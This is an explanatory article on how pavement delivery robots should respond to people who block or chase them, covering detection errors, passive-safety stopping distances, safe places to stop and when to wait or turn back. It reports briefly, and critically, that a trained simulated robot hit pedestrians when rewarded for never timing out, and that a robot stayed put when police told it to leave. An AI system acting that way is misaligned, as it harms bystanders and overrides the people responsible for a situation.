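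*Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reports that the model correctly described people's behaviour in only 65 of the 108 clips where someone's gaze triggered the system. In ambiguous scenes, the right action was to "probe", meaning to do something small and see how the person responded. A small robot could probe by turning on the spot in front of someone who seems to be blocking it.

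Sound is even harder to interpret. For *BERSting at the Screams* (Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues, 2025), 98 actors spoke and shouted short phrases at home while a phone recorded them from various distances. The best speech recogniser got about 30% of the words wrong overall and 37% when the actors shouted. The phrases were deliberately nonsensical ("zebra cats walking on lamps"), so a plain "stop" is probably easier to recognise, though a street adds traffic noise.

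Recognising emotion went much worse. The best system picked the intended emotion out of seven 32% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Another system, which chose between four emotions and had not been adjusted to these recordings, labelled most clips as anger. A robot that relied on it would classify nearly everyone who raised their voice as angry.

Listening for particular words is safer than reacting to loudness. The call-for-help detector in *Noise-Agnostic Multitask Whisper Training for Reducing False Alarm Errors in Call-for-Help Detection* (2025) first checks whether a sound is speech, then transcribes it and compares the words with a set of emergencies, so loudness alone doesn't trigger it. Loudness also doesn't show whom a person is shouting at, and two people quarrelling beside the robot may have no interest in it.

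### Why most alarms would be wrong

Suppose a developer nevertheless builds a good pursuit detector. All the figures in this example are invented. Of the people who run behind a robot, 1 in 200 is chasing it, and the rest are jogging, catching a bus or playing. The detector identifies 90% of the chases and gives a false alarm for 5% of the other runners.

Out of 10,000 runners, 50 are chasing the robot, and the detector correctly flags 45 of them. It also flags about 498 of the other 9,950, who are just out for a run. Only about 8% of its roughly 543 alarms are therefore correct.

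Catching every chase would raise the share of correct alarms only to 9%, because harmless runners far outnumber chasers and cause all the false alarms. Cutting the original detector's false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share to 31%. If 1 runner in 20 were chasing the robot, as might happen outside a stadium after a match, about half of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

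Nobody has published the proportion of people running near a delivery robot who mean to abuse it. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) cites estimates of robot abuse in general, ranging from 8% of people for physical abuse to just under 50% for verbal abuse. In the field study *Too good to be true* (2024), several people abused a robot while 388 ignored it. Neither paper gives a separate count for people who were running.

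Waiting for a second alarm helps less than it would if the two alarms were independent, because a jogger who looks like a pursuer now will still look like one a second later. If they were independent, a pair of alarms would be right 62% of the time. Sharma, Ahuja and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection*, found the same pattern in a phone app that listens for screams and crying. Its false alarms came in runs because the background noise that caused them persisted. A second stage of filtering cut the false-alarm rate from about 10% to 1%, which still meant roughly 15 minutes of false alarms a day. The app therefore sends clips to the user's friends, who listen before anyone calls the police. A remote operator could check a delivery robot's alarms in the same way, though this would add some delay.

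Most alarms will be false, so the robot's response must be harmless when the alarm is wrong. Slowing down gently, leaving more room and alerting the operator are all harmless on a wide pavement. The robot can also keep its last few minutes of recording, provided it deletes them if the operator finds nothing. A siren, an accusation over the loudspeaker or a sudden burst of speed would do harm, mainly to innocent people. Even stopping can be harmful if the robot brakes sharply in front of a jogger or halts in the path of traffic. The lack of an alarm is also weak evidence that nobody is chasing the robot, because this detector misses one chase in ten.

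### People whom the software will misread

A person trying to help can look like an attacker to a robot's sensors. Suppose a dog's lead catches on a robot's wheel and the robot keeps driving. The owner runs after the robot, shouts and grabs it. The owner's speed, loudness and contact all suggest an attack, but if the robot responded by speeding up, it would drag the dog. The robot's motors may provide other evidence, since a lead wound round an axle should make one wheel motor work harder than the other. If the robot stops and keeps its wheels still, the owner can free the dog.

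The robot should be just as cautious when someone shouts a warning, such as one about an approaching truck. On a pavement, it should stop when anyone shouts "stop". Pranksters will exploit this and make some deliveries late. On a crossing, the robot also has to check that stopping won't leave it in a traffic lane.

Touch can also carry information. In *HINT-Blimp* (2026), people guided a small robotic airship with pushes and voice commands. One participant pushed it towards the wrong goal and then told it to go right, which sent it in a curve round an obstacle that only the participant knew about. Those participants had instructions to help, and a street robot that obeyed every push could end up in the road. Even so, its software shouldn't record every push as an assault.

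These errors will affect some groups more than others. Children run, double back and scream for fun, so motion software will probably rate them as unpredictable and sound detectors will rate them as distressed. It is good for the robot to keep extra distance from them, but it should not raise an alarm each time a school lets out.

A wheelchair user who leaves the obvious route to reach a dropped kerb looks to the software much like the walkers who avoided the spill. The robot's confidence falls and it tries to leave more room, which on a narrow pavement could mean stopping in the way. If the wheelchair user then has no room to pass and waits in front of it, a rule based only on how long someone stays there will count them as a blocker. Fisac and colleagues recorded only people on foot, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

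A robot's errors are likely to hide a person's distress. The actors in the study by Tuttösí and colleagues often performed sadness as loud sobbing, which the people preparing the recordings found easy to confuse with joy or anger. The best speech recogniser got 39% of the words wrong in sad speech and 34% in frightened speech, compared with 22% in neutral speech. A robot could therefore log someone sobbing for help as an angry person saying nothing intelligible, so the operator should hear the audio as well as see the label.

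## How can a robot avoid hitting a person who will not keep clear?

To avoid driving into a person, a robot's software needs only the distance to the person, an upper limit on the person's speed and how quickly the robot can stop. It does not need to know what the person feels or wants. Engineers can use these three quantities to prove mathematically that a robot is safe, though in a narrower sense than most people would expect.

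Nobody can prove that contact will never happen. Avride's robot has a top speed of 5 mph, or about 2.2 metres per second (m/s). Someone running at 4 m/s would close a ten-metre gap in under six seconds, even if the robot drove straight away from them along an empty path. Pavements are rarely that clear, and a robot that could outrun people would endanger everyone else on them. Once the robot has stopped, anyone can walk up and touch it.

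A developer can instead promise that the robot will be stationary when contact happens. A runner who collides with a stationary 150-pound robot may still get hurt, but the robot won't add speed to the collision or run anyone over.

### Static, passive and passive friendly safety

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) give exact definitions of this promise in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. A robot has *static safety* if it never touches a stationary obstacle. This covers walls and bins, but not people.

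A robot has *passive safety* if it never touches anything while it is moving, so contact can happen only once it has stopped. The only assumption about people is that nobody moves faster than a known top speed. They may turn, double back or charge at the robot.

*Passive friendly safety* also requires the robot to stop early enough for an approaching person to stop too. The developer therefore has to assume how quickly people react and how sharply they can slow down. The extra room protects a jogger who notices the stopped robot late. It helps much less with someone who wants to hit the robot, because that person won't try to stop.

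### How much distance the robot needs

Suppose a robot is driving at speed v towards a person who can move at up to speed V. The software makes a new decision every ε seconds. In the worst case, the person starts towards the robot just after a decision, and that decision was to accelerate as hard as possible, at rate A. The robot can brake at rate b. The distance it needs comes from three steps:

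1. Before the next decision, the robot travels εv + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε.
2. It then brakes to a stop, which takes (v + Aε)/b seconds and another (v + Aε)²/(2b) metres.
3. During all this time the person approaches at full speed and covers V × (ε + (v + Aε)/b).

Adding these distances and rearranging them gives the condition that Mitsch and colleagues use for passive safety:

d > v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

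The first term is the robot's ordinary braking distance, and the second is how far the person moves toward the robot while it brakes. The rest accounts for the delay before the robot reacts, including any speed it may gain during that delay.

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s (a brisk walking pace) needs up to 0.9 seconds and 0.8 metres to stop if it brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at 1 m/s² and makes ten decisions a second. Someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.35 metres in that time, so the robot needs about 2.1 metres of clear space. Someone running at 4 m/s covers 3.6 metres, so the robot needs about 4.4 metres.

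The runner's own movement makes up more than four-fifths of that distance. Good brakes help mainly by giving the runner less time to close the gap. If wet leaves halved the robot's braking, it would need 8.2 metres instead of 4.4. If the same robot drove at Avride's top speed on a dry pavement, it would need about 6.7 metres.

For passive friendly safety, the developer adds the distance the person needs to react and stop. If people react in half a second and slow down at 4 m/s² (both invented figures), the total rises to about 3.2 metres for the walker and 8.4 metres for the runner.

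Developers should calculate these distances rather than copy them from the paper. One of its tables gives a minimum passive-safety distance of 0.61 metres where the formula gives 1.70 metres. Both figures are for a robot and a person each moving at 1 m/s, with the robot accelerating and braking at 1 m/s² and making decisions 20 times a second. The table seems to repeat the distances for stationary obstacles. The paper's speed limits for the same robot do fit the formula. They allow it to travel at 0.77 m/s with 1.25 metres of clear space, and at about 0.12 m/s with 0.25 metres.

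### How the proof works

Testing can only show that a robot stopped in time in the cases tested. To cover every case, Mitsch and colleagues describe the encounter as a loop. The person picks any direction and any speed up to V. The robot's software then brakes fully, stays still if already stopped, or accelerates along a new curve. It may accelerate only if everyone is further away than the formula's distance. Both then move for at most ε seconds, and the loop starts again.

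The loop can run in infinitely many ways, so the proof relies on a condition that no pass through it can break:

while the robot is moving, its distance from every person is greater than v²/(2b) + Vv/b

The condition holds at the start because the robot is standing still. When the robot brakes, the gap between it and the person shrinks by at most v + V metres per second, while the required distance shrinks by exactly that much, so the gap stays larger. When the robot accelerates, the formula already includes enough extra distance for one more interval. The condition therefore holds after any number of passes. Since the required distance is above zero whenever the robot is moving, the robot can't touch anyone until it has stopped.

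Mitsch and colleagues checked the argument with a theorem prover, a program that accepts only valid logical steps. They left the speeds and rates as symbols, so the proof covers any robot and any person whose figures the developer enters. If the figures are wrong, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the example robot leaves 2.1 metres because it assumes that people only walk, but somebody runs at it at 4 m/s. They would collide after the robot had braked for only 0.3 seconds, while it was still moving at 1 m/s.

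A robot that never moves is also passively safe, so the paper includes proofs that a safe robot can still get somewhere. The proof about crossing another party's path assumes that the party keeps moving at some minimum speed. Without this assumption, the party could stand in the way forever, and no software could guarantee that the robot would get past. The proof therefore doesn't cover Carolyn Marvin, who stands in the robot's way for a quarter of an hour.

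### What this means on a narrow pavement

The table shows the speed, rounded down, above which the example robot must brake at each distance. The distance is from the edge of the robot to the nearest part of the person.

| Distance to the nearest person | If people might walk at the robot (1.5 m/s) | If people might run at it (4 m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 m | 0.17 m/s | must stand still |
| 1 m | 0.71 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
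| 2 m | 1.41 m/s | 0.60 m/s |
| 3 m | 1.50 m/s (full speed) | 0.99 m/s |

On a four-foot pavement, a robot of the maximum width that Pennsylvania allows leaves a gap of about 0.4 metres beside it. A developer who assumes that people only walk can let the robot creep past somebody standing in that gap at about ten metres a minute, but one who assumes that anyone might run must keep it still until the person moves.

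The formula requires the same distance from a person beside the robot as from a person in front of it, which is stricter than necessary. Mitsch and colleagues also prove a version that measures the distance from the person to the robot's planned path. Under that version, the example robot could drive at full speed past a walker 1.35 metres from its path, but that distance is still more than the width of a four-foot pavement.

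People behind the robot cause a different problem. Under strict passive safety, the robot must brake for a runner four metres behind it, even if driving on would keep the two apart for longer. It must also brake for someone who only wants to overtake. Landymore, writing for the technology site Futurism, mentions a man on a mobility scooter who filmed a delivery robot repeatedly braking in front of him and cutting him off as he tried to get round it (Landymore, in *Delivery Robot Gets Stuck on Train Tracks, Gets Obliterated by Locomotive*). It is unclear why that robot did so, but one that stopped whenever anyone came close behind it would behave in much the same way.

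Mitsch and colleagues offer a weaker rule, *passive orientation safety*. The robot is responsible only for obstacles it could see when it chose its path, and it must be able to stop within the area it could see. They recommend the rule for places such as roads with lanes, where everyone can tell which way a vehicle will go. It suits a pavement less well, because people approach from all sides and may not know where the robot's sensors point.

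A better remedy might be a more realistic limit on how people move. In the formula, a person can go from standing still to 4 m/s instantly, which nobody can do. If people could speed up by at most 3 m/s² (another invented figure), someone standing still could cover only 1.2 metres in the 0.9 seconds the robot needs to stop. The robot would then need 2 metres instead of 4.4. This version would need its own proof, and measurements of how quickly people, including children, speed up when they start to run.

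### Assuming the worst

The passive-safety formula is a simple case of *worst-case reachability analysis*, in which the software calculates every position a person could reach within a given time and keeps the robot out of all of them. If the only known limit on the person's movement is their top speed, these positions form a disc around the person with a radius equal to that speed multiplied by the time.

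The disc that a runner could reach has a radius of 3.6 metres after 0.9 seconds and 12 metres after three seconds. A planner that looks three seconds ahead and avoids the whole disc will find no permitted path along most pavements, even past somebody sitting on a bench. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) call such predictions "overly conservative", partly because they usually don't use anything the robot has observed about the person.

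Their alternative starts with a probabilistic forecast of where the person is going. The software discards every action whose probability is below a chosen threshold, treats the rest as equally possible, and calculates the positions the person could reach through them. The exact probabilities then matter less, as long as the forecast puts the person's real actions above the threshold.

In their main example, the robot predicted that a person would walk to one of two goals, but the person walked straight between them. A standard forecast gave this route too little probability, and the robot collided with the person. The new method kept the person's route in the forecast because walking straight ahead was still likely enough, and the robot went round safely without avoiding the full worst-case area. The researchers also demonstrated the method on a small wheeled robot, using a motion-capture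 system to track a volunteer.

The method protects a robot from moderately wrong forecasts, but it may discard the possibility of an attack because, for example, someone walking steadily towards a bus stop seems very unlikely to turn and charge. The software can also take a long time to identify how a person is behaving. In another example, it initially assigned a 90% probability to a person moving at random, when they were walking straight. It took between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to raise the probability of walking straight to 90%, and a runner covers about 45 metres in 11.2 seconds.

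The robot should assume the worst about how a person will move during the second or so it needs to stop, and use forecasts of their movement to choose a route beyond that. A safety layer, a small and separately checked part of the control software, can enforce the stopping distance whichever route the planner chooses. People will sometimes block the planned path, but the robot will be able to stop when they do.

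### Where stopping is dangerous

A robot also needs to stop in a safe place. A *safe state* is a condition that the robot can reach and hold without endangering anyone. This is often a standstill, but passive safety allows the robot to stop anywhere, including dangerous places such as a railway line.

**Kerb ramps.** In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a University of Pittsburgh doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street. In an account on the website of the National Center on Disability and Journalism, she says a Starship robot sat on the ramp she needed and didn't move as the walk signal was ending. Girma (2020) quotes her as saying she squeezed up over the kerb beside the ramp "in a panic".

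The robot was passively safe throughout because it stood still and touched nobody. It was arguably passive friendly too, because Ackerman had plenty of room to stop, but stopping would have left her in the road. Under both definitions, a person counts as safe once they have avoided hitting the robot, but someone who urgently needs the space it occupies is still not safe.

The university paused the trial (The Pitt News, *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns*, 2019). Starship said its robots were supposed to wait behind the ramp and blamed a mapping error at that junction (FreightWaves, *Socializing the autonomous robot*). The company then changed the routes to leave extra space at crossings, and testing resumed (CBS News, *Food Delivery Robot Resumes Testing On Pitt Campus*).

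A better map helps only where it is accurate. The robot is in a safe state when it is on level pavement and both the ramp and the way off it are clear. If it is on a ramp when somebody approaches, it should leave by whichever side is free of people. It must check behind itself first. Landymore also reports that a Starship robot suddenly reversed into a woman and knocked her to the ground, leaving her with back pain and a gash in her arm.

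**Road crossings.** A robot in a traffic lane can hurt people who never come near it. On 26 October 2026 a Starship robot entered a crossing in Tallinn against a red light, and a bus driver braked sharply before hitting it. Standing passengers fell, and Tallinn Transport said up to nine people were injured, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*.

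When a robot is crossing a road, its safe state is on the pavement, at whichever kerb it can reach sooner without driving at anyone. Its software should look for a way off the road before the robot leaves the kerb. The robot should enter the road only if the signal leaves enough time to cross and the far side has room for it without blocking the ramp. It should keep the way back available for as long as possible, in case somebody steps in front of it halfway across.

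Strict passive safety can keep a robot in the road longer, because people often walk within two metres of it on a crossing and it would have to stop for each of them. The robot should at most slow down for someone behind or beside it, provided its path leads away from them. This gives up part of the guarantee for a few seconds to get the robot out of traffic. It must still stop for anyone directly in front. If people block both directions, the robot has no safe state left, and it should stand still with its lights on while a remote operator asks them to move.

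On 15 January 2026, a Coco delivery robot stood on a level crossing in Miami for about 15 minutes before a passenger train destroyed it. According to Fox Business' *SEE IT*, Coco blamed a rare hardware failure and said its robots had crossed the same tracks several times a day for over a year. A delivery driver had warned the company a few minutes before the train arrived. A train at speed may need more than a kilometre to stop, according to The Straits Times' *Uber Eats delivery robot stuck on track loses high-speed stand-off with train*, so a train driver who brakes on seeing the robot probably can't stop in time.

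At a level crossing, a robot is safe only when it is clear of the tracks, on either side. It should not start across until it can see enough free space beyond them, and if a person then blocks it, it should back out at once rather than wait. Neither rule would have saved the robot in Miami, because it couldn't move. If a robot is stuck on the tracks, the operator has to contact the railway immediately. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing routes without level crossings, even if some deliveries take longer.

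**Ambulances and emergency scenes.** In January 2026, an ambulance carrying a patient collided with a Coco robot in Hollywood. Nobody was injured, but a second ambulance had to complete the journey (CBS News, *Ambulance collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood, no injuries reported*, 2026). In April, two robots stopped beside paramedics and police officers who were helping a distressed man on a Hollywood pavement. One backed out after half a minute. The other stayed less than a foot from the group for about three minutes, until the responders took the man away on a stretcher (Landymore, *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident*, 2026).

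Some companies regard this as correct behaviour. During an armed police operation in Arizona, officers told a delivery robot to leave, but it stayed until the end and they had to change their plan for entering a house. Its owners said that it had worked as intended by stopping and waiting safely, according to Mediafax's *Un robot de livrări a refuzat să părăsească zona*. (That robot uses roads and cycle lanes at up to 20 mph, so it is considerably faster than a pavement robot.)

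The robot hit nobody, but it was in the way of people doing urgent work. When a siren approaches, a robot should stop at the edge of the pavement, clearing the road first if it is on a crossing. It should stop well short of an emergency scene, then go back the way it came and take another route. If it is already among the responders, a remote operator should drive it out slowly, following any instructions the responders give.

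An ordinary emergency stop can be dangerous on a legged robot, because many legged robots fall when they lose power. If a robot 1.3 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its top would hit the ground at about 6 m/s, faster than the runner in the earlier example. It could land on anyone within about 1.3 metres.

A legged robot may also have to take a quick step to keep its balance when someone shoves it, possibly towards that person or a child standing behind it. Passive safety for a wheeled robot depends on it staying where it stopped, and a legged robot can't be relied on to do that while standing. The developer has to increase the distance the robot keeps from people to allow for the length of a recovery step and the area in which it could fall.

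For most legged robots the safe state is therefore a stable crouch or sitting position, low enough that they would not fall far if they lost power. The robot should lower itself slowly, before anyone is close enough to be hit. If someone is already within reach, it should keep its motors on and stay balanced until there is room to sit or crouch. Sitting down abruptly could injure the person or, as in the blind-corner scenario Zhu and colleagues describe, frighten them into hitting the robot.

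## Should a blocked robot wait, go round or turn back?

A safe-distance rule determines when a robot stops, but not what it does next. If a person is still in its way, the robot can wait for them to leave, steer round them, or turn back and take another route. Going round adds only a few seconds if there is room, but a narrow pavement rarely has room. Waiting could cause a short or long delay, depending on when the person leaves, which is uncertain.

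### What the companies say their robots do

Avride's stated policy is that a blocked robot should stop and wait, although Fox News reports that a remote team can take control in "an extraordinary situation". Avride hasn't said how long a robot must be blocked before the situation counts as extraordinary.

Starship's policy is more active. Its robots try to go round the person or ask them to move, according to the 2023 statement in Interesting Engineering. According to Starship's *Robots 'in the wild'* (2022), the robot slows down and changes course if the person is far enough away, and otherwise stops as quickly and safely as it can. On a narrow pavement, it reverses out of the way. If a robot meets a wheelchair on a narrow path, it announces that a human operator is taking over and then reverses, according to Starship's *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026).

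These are the companies' own descriptions, and no outsider seems to have checked how often the robots behave as described. Reversing also carries a risk. According to a police report that 404 Media obtained, a Starship robot at Arizona State University knocked a woman over, began to drive away, then reversed towards her while she was still on the ground. This is probably the same fall that Landymore describes.

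### The freezing robot problem

Sometimes a robot stops even though the people around it would let it through. Trautman, Ma and colleagues call this the "freezing robot problem" in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*. Once the surroundings are complicated enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres.

One cause is vague forecasts, which leave the robot almost no free space. Better forecasts would help, but *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains why even perfect ones wouldn't solve the problem.

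People change course when a robot approaches, so a planner that leaves out the robot's effect on their movement can miss a way through. For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) filmed Starship robots in two English towns for about 12 hours. In one clip, two people walking side by side towards a robot fill the pavement. A planner given their exact route would find no gap if it treated that route as fixed. As the robot approached, the pair moved into single file and squeezed past a lamp post to let it through.

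Trautman and colleagues predict the robot's path and the people's paths together, assuming that everyone makes some room for everyone else. They tested this approach in 488 runs through dense crowds, where they consider a model of cooperation critical.

The assumption that people will make room for the robot is wrong when somebody blocks it on purpose. If Carolyn Marvin does this, for example, the model predicts that she will step aside, but she won't. The planner can still use expected cooperation to choose a route through a crowd, as long as the safety layer stops the robot whenever people don't make room.

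Training a robot never to freeze can lead it to hit people. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2027), in *TASC*, trained a simulated service robot with a reward for moving forward and the same penalty for running out of time as for hitting somebody. It ran out of time in fewer than 0.5% of 30,000 runs, but it hit a pedestrian in 4.5% of the runs with five pedestrians and 17.4% of the runs with ten.

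Most of these collisions happened when pedestrians walked into a robot they had seen, because the simulated pedestrians would steer round the robot but never slow down for it. Stopping the robot whenever it estimated a collision was less than two seconds away raised the collision rate with ten pedestrians present to 30.9%. But real people mostly avoid walking into things that have stopped. Malmir and colleagues say that a temporary stop is the safer failure among real people, and that their low timeout rate is not a target for deployment.

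### The halting problem

A robot that stops safely can still leave people unsure what to do. For *Walking with Robots* (2026), Brown, Pelikan and Broth filmed two kinds of cleaning robot at a large European airport. In one clip, a couple and a mother with her child were crossing a hall as a robot approached. It could have driven on and cleared their path in time, but it stopped in the middle of it, so they stopped too. After a few seconds they began to walk round it, one group on each side. The robot then set off again into the path of the mother and child, and the mother had to pull the child along almost at a run to get past.

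The people in the hall couldn't tell whether the robot had stopped to let them pass or was stuck, so they didn't know who should go first. Researchers call this the *halting problem*, a term from earlier work on self-driving cars that is unrelated to the halting problem in computer science.

In another clip, a robot headed for the gap between the first two people in a café queue. They moved apart for it, but it stopped and wiggled from side to side. The second person then made the gap wider. Although both people had cooperated, the robot didn't use the gap. It turned away and went round the far end of the queue, where a third person had to step aside.

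Brown and colleagues chose clips from six hours of film to illustrate problems, so their study can't show how common those problems are. But Pelikan and colleagues filmed Starship's robots causing similar ones. A pedestrian walking behind one robot nearly tripped when it braked for no visible reason while crossing some markings on the ground. A window cleaner stopped work and stepped aside to let another robot pass, but it slowed down, so he told it to hurry up and gave it a little kick. Software that counted every kick as abuse would have misclassified this one, because he was helping the robot.

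A robot that stops for someone should stay stopped until they have passed, even if a gap opens sooner. It should then set off slowly, away from the side they are using. This delays the robot by a few seconds, but people can learn to rely on it behaving this way.

### Learning how long obstacles stay

If nobody passes and the way remains closed, the robot needs a rule for when to give up. Sahak, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, present a method that learns one from experience. The robot travels on a map of known routes, made up of junctions and the stretches between them. It can try to steer round an obstacle first, and OSCAR takes over if the stretch remains impassable:

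1. A vision-language model looks at a lidar image and labels the obstacle as a person, a chair, a bin or a cardboard tube.
2. The software looks up the *survival curve* for that label, which gives the chance that such an obstacle will still be there after any number of seconds.
3. For each possible waiting limit, the software calculates the expected time to the destination. If the obstacle leaves before the limit, the robot can carry on along its route. If not, the robot has spent the whole limit waiting and still has to take the detour. The calculation weights each outcome by its probability.
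4. The robot waits up to the limit with the lowest expected time, then turns back if the obstacle is still there.
5. The software records how long the robot saw the obstacle stay and updates the curve after the trip. For the rest of the trip it also remembers which stretch was blocked and for how long, because the obstacle may have gone by the time the robot could return.

When the robot turns back, it records only that the obstacle stayed longer than the robot did, not its total time there. OSCAR handles these incomplete records with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for such data.

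In an invented example, a robot has met ten chairs. Somebody moved four of them after 20 seconds, so 60% were still in place. The robot gave up on three others after 30 seconds. It kept watching the last three, and somebody moved one of those after 60 seconds. The estimated share still in place therefore falls by a third, to 40%. Leaving out the three chairs that the robot gave up on would give 29%, which is too low because those chairs had already outlasted four of the others. Sahak and colleagues tested the same mistake and found that it cut the estimated average stay to 206 seconds, when the true figure was 246. Keeping the incomplete records gave 241.

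They simulated 100 runs of 1,000 trips each, with about 5% of the stretches blocked at any time:

| Rule | Average time to destination |
| --- | --- |
| Always turn back | 265 s |
| Always wait | 218 s |
| Wait for people, turn back for everything else | 211 s |
| OSCAR | 161 s |
| OSCAR with the true survival curves | 159 s |

OSCAR changed route only about once every two trips, so most of its advantage over always turning back came from waiting. It needed fewer than 20 observations of each kind of obstacle to get within 1% of the version that knew the true curves. Under another rule, which treated every blocked stretch as closed for the rest of the trip, the robot reached its destination within an hour on only 13% of trips. On a map where detours were very long, OSCAR did about as well as always waiting.

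A real robot then made 50 trips through a university atrium while the researchers placed and removed obstacles on a schedule. Its trip times fell with experience and settled at about 200 seconds. In another test, people and chairs came and went as they normally would. The robot usually waited for people up to the maximum time the researchers allowed, and turned back more often for chairs. The vision-language model labelled a few obstacles as bins or tubes, although neither was present.

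People who block a robot on purpose fit the method less well. OSCAR has one curve for all people, so a man tying his shoelace and a protester get the same waiting limit. In principle the curve could include both, but the robot has to meet some protesters first. If 5% of blockers are the kind who stay, there is a 36% chance that its first 20 blockers include none. The simulated obstacles also appear independently of the robot, whereas Marvin is there because of it. OSCAR's labelling prompt is limited too, since it only allows person, chair, bin or tube. It has no correct label for the pet baby goat that a Serve robot in Los Angeles once froze in front of, according to Fortune (2025).

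### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 95% of the people who block a robot stay for an average of 10 seconds, and the other 5% stay for an average of 12 minutes. Within each group, the chance that someone leaves in the next second doesn't depend on how long they have been there. Suppose also that turning back adds 60 seconds to the trip.

Waiting one more second delays the robot by one second, but if the person leaves during that second, the robot avoids the 60-second detour. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance that the person leaves in the next second is more than 1 in 60.

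At first the chance is about 1 in 11. Most of the quick leavers soon go, so anyone who remains is increasingly likely to be one of the 5% who stay long. After 47 seconds, about 85% of the people still there are long stayers, and the chance has fallen to 1 in 60. The robot should then turn back.

| Longest the robot waits before turning back | Average delay |
| --- | --- |
| 0 s (turns back at once) | 60 s |
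| 10 s | 30 s |
| 30 s | 16 s |
| 47 s | 15 s |
| 2 minutes | 18 s |
| No limit | 46 s |

The last row is roughly Avride's stated policy, if no operator steps in. It causes three times as much delay as the best rule, and most of that delay comes from the few people who block the robot for a long time.

Having a waiting limit matters much more than its exact length, since any limit between half a minute and a minute works almost equally well. If the quick leavers took 30 seconds on average instead of 10, the best limit would double to about 95 seconds, but a robot that still left after 47 seconds would lose only about three seconds more on average. The length of the detour matters when it is extreme. A robot with a five-minute detour should wait about 69 seconds, and one whose detour takes longer than 12 minutes should never turn back.

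The calculation counts only the robot's time, so it applies only where the robot can wait without getting in anyone else's way. Alisa Grishman, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, said in 2019 that a Starship robot had blocked her on a pavement, according to The Spoon. A robot in that position should back out as soon as it safely can, even if the calculation favours waiting.

### When the person follows

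If the person steps sideways whenever the robot does, the robot can't go round them. The sidestepping is also evidence about how long they will stay. Suppose that long stayers match a sideways movement three times as often as other people do (another invented figure). Each match then triples the odds that this person is a long stayer, so the robot should turn back about 11 seconds sooner. With three matches, it should turn back after 14 seconds instead of 47. This assumes that accidental matches are independent of each other, which they probably aren't, so a cautious developer would give each match less weight.

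Turning back works only if the person doesn't follow the robot. Someone who steps sideways to block it on a pavement may not want to follow it round the block, in which case the detour adds 60 seconds. If they do follow, the robot has lost 60 seconds and is no closer to getting past them.

If every long stayer followed the robot all the way, the robot should never take the detour, because it would lose 46 seconds on average by waiting and more by leaving. If only half of them followed, turning back would still be worth trying, but after a wait of about 55 seconds instead of 47. The detour stops being worth trying only when more than 11 in 12 would follow.

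The robot can't know in advance whether the person will follow it, so it should try retreating once. If the person follows, further dodging is pointless, and children would probably treat it as a game. The robot should then stop where other people can get past and leave the decision to its operator, who can talk to the person, keep waiting or cancel the delivery.

Nobody has published how long blockers stay or how many follow the robot. Avride's "minute or so" for curious people and Marvin's 10 or 15 minutes suggest that the invented figures aren't wildly off, but the first is a company's general impression and the second describes only one protester. Operators could calculate real survival curves from their logs.

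### Can anyone stop a robot that always yields?

The more widely people know that they can stop the robot by standing in its way, the more of them may try it. Designers may be tempted to make the robot a little pushier, for example by having it creep towards a blocker until they give way.

If a robot pushes forward but always stops before contact, a determined blocker like Marvin would only have to stand still. The people who gave way would be those who didn't know that the robot would stop, or who couldn't risk a fall, such as a frightened passer-by or somebody with poor balance. These are the people the robot should disturb least. If it didn't stop, the 150-pound robot would drive into people to deliver a meal on time.

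Yielding causes little delay at present, an average of 15 seconds per blocker with the figures in the example. If blocking became fashionable and half of all blockers were long stayers, the average would rise to just under 50 seconds for a robot that could get away from them, and to about six minutes for one that they all followed. An organised group could therefore shut down deliveries in a neighbourhood.

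That would be a serious problem for the company, but the result would be late and cancelled meals, which it can refund. The company can also take its case to the city council or the police.

The case against pushing past a person is weaker when the cargo is urgent. If a robot is carrying medicine that somebody needs within the hour, a 15-minute delay could do more harm than a bruised shin. But the robot can't tell how badly a push would hurt a particular person. The sender knows beforehand that the medicine is urgent, and should use a human courier for anything that can't wait.

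## Should a chased robot flee, stop or seek other people?

A robot that yields to everyone in front of it still needs a rule for someone who runs up from behind. Driving away gains very little time. A runner who starts ten metres behind a robot fleeing at 5 mph catches it in under six seconds, about three seconds later than if it had stood still.

Fleeing also endangers bystanders. At 5 mph the robot has more than twice the kinetic energy it has at a brisk walking pace, and people ahead of it have less time to react. A safety layer that enforces strict passive safety would end the escape about two seconds into the chase anyway, by making the robot brake once the runner came within 6.7 metres. The developer mainly has to decide what the robot does before then and where it stops.

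### Moving towards adults

The best-known escape method comes from the Osaka shopping complex where children kicked and punched Robovie 2. If people ignored its requests to step aside, the robot went in the opposite direction, but that didn't stop the children. Dražen Brščić and colleagues, who ran the study, then wrote software to help it leave before the abuse began. It works roughly as follows, according to IEEE Spectrum:

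1. The researchers built a statistical model of the abuse they had observed, which happened mainly when children were in groups and no adults were nearby.
2. When the robot meets someone, the model estimates the probability of abuse. It uses the length of the interaction, the density of pedestrians, and whether the people nearby are taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. Height stands in for age.
3. The researchers combined the model with a simulator of pedestrian behaviour, so that the robot could predict abuse and not just react to it.
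4. If the risk is high, the robot heads for a busier area or a taller person, so that an adult is there to intervene.

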